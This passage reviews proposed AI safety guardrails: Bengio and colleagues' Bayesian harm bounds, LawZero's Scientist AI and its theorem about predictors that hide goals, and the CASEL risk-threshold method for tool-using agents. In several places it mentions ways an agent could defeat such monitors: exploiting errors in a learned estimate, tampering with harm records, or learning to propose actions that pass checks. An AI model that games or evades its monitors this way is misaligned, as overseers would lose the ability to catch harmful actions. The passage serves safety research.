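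For intermediate values of α, the fourth guardrail performed about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer it to averaging, which is simpler, except for someone willing to give up most of the reward for safety.

In a separate test, the agent chose actions at random, with no guardrail to block them and no explosions, and the researchers compared the fourth guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities of harm. As α grew, the guardrail kept fewer theories and its estimates fell. At large values of α, the estimates were usually too low for actions with a true probability of 0.5. Across all actions, the estimates were high enough more often than the theory guarantees, but mainly because of the less dangerous actions. A guardrail can therefore perform well overall and still underestimate the probability of harm for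 the more dangerous actions.

The mathematical guarantee is that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, but this bound falls to zero once α reaches about 0.001. The game was also a favourable test because the true theory was always in the set and a computer can easily calculate the posteriors of 1,024 theories.

### Objections

Bengio and colleagues argue that even if the set of theories does not contain the true one, independent data still lead the posterior towards the theories closest to the truth, measured by KL divergence. But a theory can predict most observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm.

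An example in their appendix shows that the posterior may not settle. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and the only two theories are that heads has a probability of 0.3 or 0.7. Both are equally far from the truth, so the posterior swings between them forever. Suppose also that an action causes harm if the next toss is heads. Whenever the posterior of the first theory exceeds 0.7, that theory has the larger product of posterior and harm probability, so the cautious estimate is 0.3 instead of the true 0.5. This will keep happening however much data the guardrail collects. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial theories, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong without modelling the whole world.

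A second objection is that realistic sets of theories are far too large for exact calculation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors and to find cautious theories quickly. They admit the network will make errors, and ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit them. Their guarantee for every possible action covers only the exact calculation. An agent that searches for actions permitted by a learned estimate is optimising against a proxy.

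Someone must also specify what counts as harm. An instruction in ordinary language can replace a formal definition, since the theories can include several interpretations of it. But the proposal does need data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce such data to future work.

Records of harm can also mislead. A theory that a variable shows whether harm occurred makes the same predictions as a theory that it shows whether anyone recorded harm, until somebody tampers with the records. A small enough α will probably keep both theories in the set until then. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

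A guardrail may block useful actions because some simple theory that fits the data predicts harm from harmless behaviour. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions, which would make such theories less probable. They do not bound how much the guardrail would hamper an agent, and in their experiment the most cautious settings blocked almost everything.

### LawZero and the Scientist AI

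In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to develop what he calls a Scientist AI, which would predict events without pursuing goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes how it could serve as a guardrail by assessing whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejecting it if so. LawZero planned to begin with open-source models, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

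The main result since then is theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask whether training could produce a predictor that understates harm to achieve a hidden goal. They propose rewarding the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for the consequences of its answers, and labelling most human statements as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor explains them instead of imitating them.

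The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues compares the probability of harm from releasing an answer with the probability of harm from withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit. On this scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 0.69, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 counts as only 0.08. A limit of 0.1 would block the first answer and allow the second, although the second adds twenty times as much risk. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

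They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of harm by more than a second limit, which applies to the system's entire use. Their theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

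Nobody has measured C or R. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is simple algebra once one assumes a limit on C, so the argument depends on their reasons for expecting C and R to be small. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed 20 errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰ if they were independent, but one in ten if a single misconception caused them all. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, though they accept that training could favour dangerous predictors by accident.

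The theorem also doesn't bound the probability that a guardrail will miss a harmful action. It measures danger using the posterior that the predictor is trained to match, and that posterior may be wrong about the world. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the harm event is very difficult, but that the choice need not be perfect for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. This argument is weaker if the guardrail has to screen another capable agent, which might find harmful actions that the definition of harm leaves out.

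In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a director of the organisation calls the Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. In the same statement, the experiments that would test the theory's assumptions are still proposals. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reported in July that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models, and that the organisation had not settled on a final product. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI. As of October 2026, no guardrail based on these bounds is known to have been deployed, and no test of one on a real AI agent has been published.

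### Setting a threshold from past actions

A guardrail can also learn from records of which actions went wrong, without using a set of theories. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) proposes such a method for language models that use tools. For each proposed action, the system multiplies a calibrated probability of failure by a score between 0 and 1 for how serious a failure would be. If the product is low, the action can go ahead at once. Otherwise, the system can run an extra check, try the action in an isolated copy of the environment, or ask a person for approval.

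The operator uses calibration records to choose the threshold. The loss is the seriousness score if an action fails and zero otherwise. For each possible threshold, the operator calculates the average loss among the recorded actions that would have gone ahead directly, then adds a Hoeffding margin corrected for the number of thresholds tested. The operator accepts the threshold if this total is at most ε, the highest average loss allowed. Because actions within one task affect each other, the operator uses only one action from each recorded task.

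In a simulation with 40,000 records, 20 thresholds and 90% confidence, the method could certify a loss limit ε of 0.014. At that limit, about 62% of actions went ahead directly, with a true average loss of 0.0035. The margin of about 0.010 therefore made up most of ε, and the method could not certify a much lower limit without more records. The true loss did not exceed ε in any setting.

The guarantee applies to the average over the actions that go ahead, whereas the Bayesian bound applies to each action. The guarantee could therefore hold even if a few very dangerous actions went ahead among many harmless ones. It also requires the records to come from the same distribution as the agent's future actions, which would no longer be true if the agent learned to propose actions that pass the check.

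Zhang and colleagues compared ways of deciding which actions to check, without using the certified threshold. Each simulated task had 20 actions, and all the methods below except the first used the same amount of computation.

| Method | Tasks with a serious failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Check the actions most likely to fail | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the actions with the highest product | 5.8% | 12.6% |
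| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |

Considering the seriousness of a failure made the largest difference. CASEL's more elaborate way of choosing a check led to no fewer serious failures than simply ranking by the product, but it needed about 30% fewer human approvals. The results depended heavily on the system's estimates. Halving the estimated probabilities of failure raised the share of tasks with a serious failure to 16.6%.

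Limiting the total risk of each task gave a worse result, 11.8%. Once a task had reached its limit, the system used its checks on low-risk actions near the end. The true expected loss also exceeded the estimate in 54% of the actions that went ahead directly, so the limit did not reliably cap the total harm.

Zhang and colleagues assumed a success rate for each type of check, for instance that human approval prevents 96% of failures. They plan to measure these rates with real agents, and they state that their results don't establish how well the method would work in deployment.
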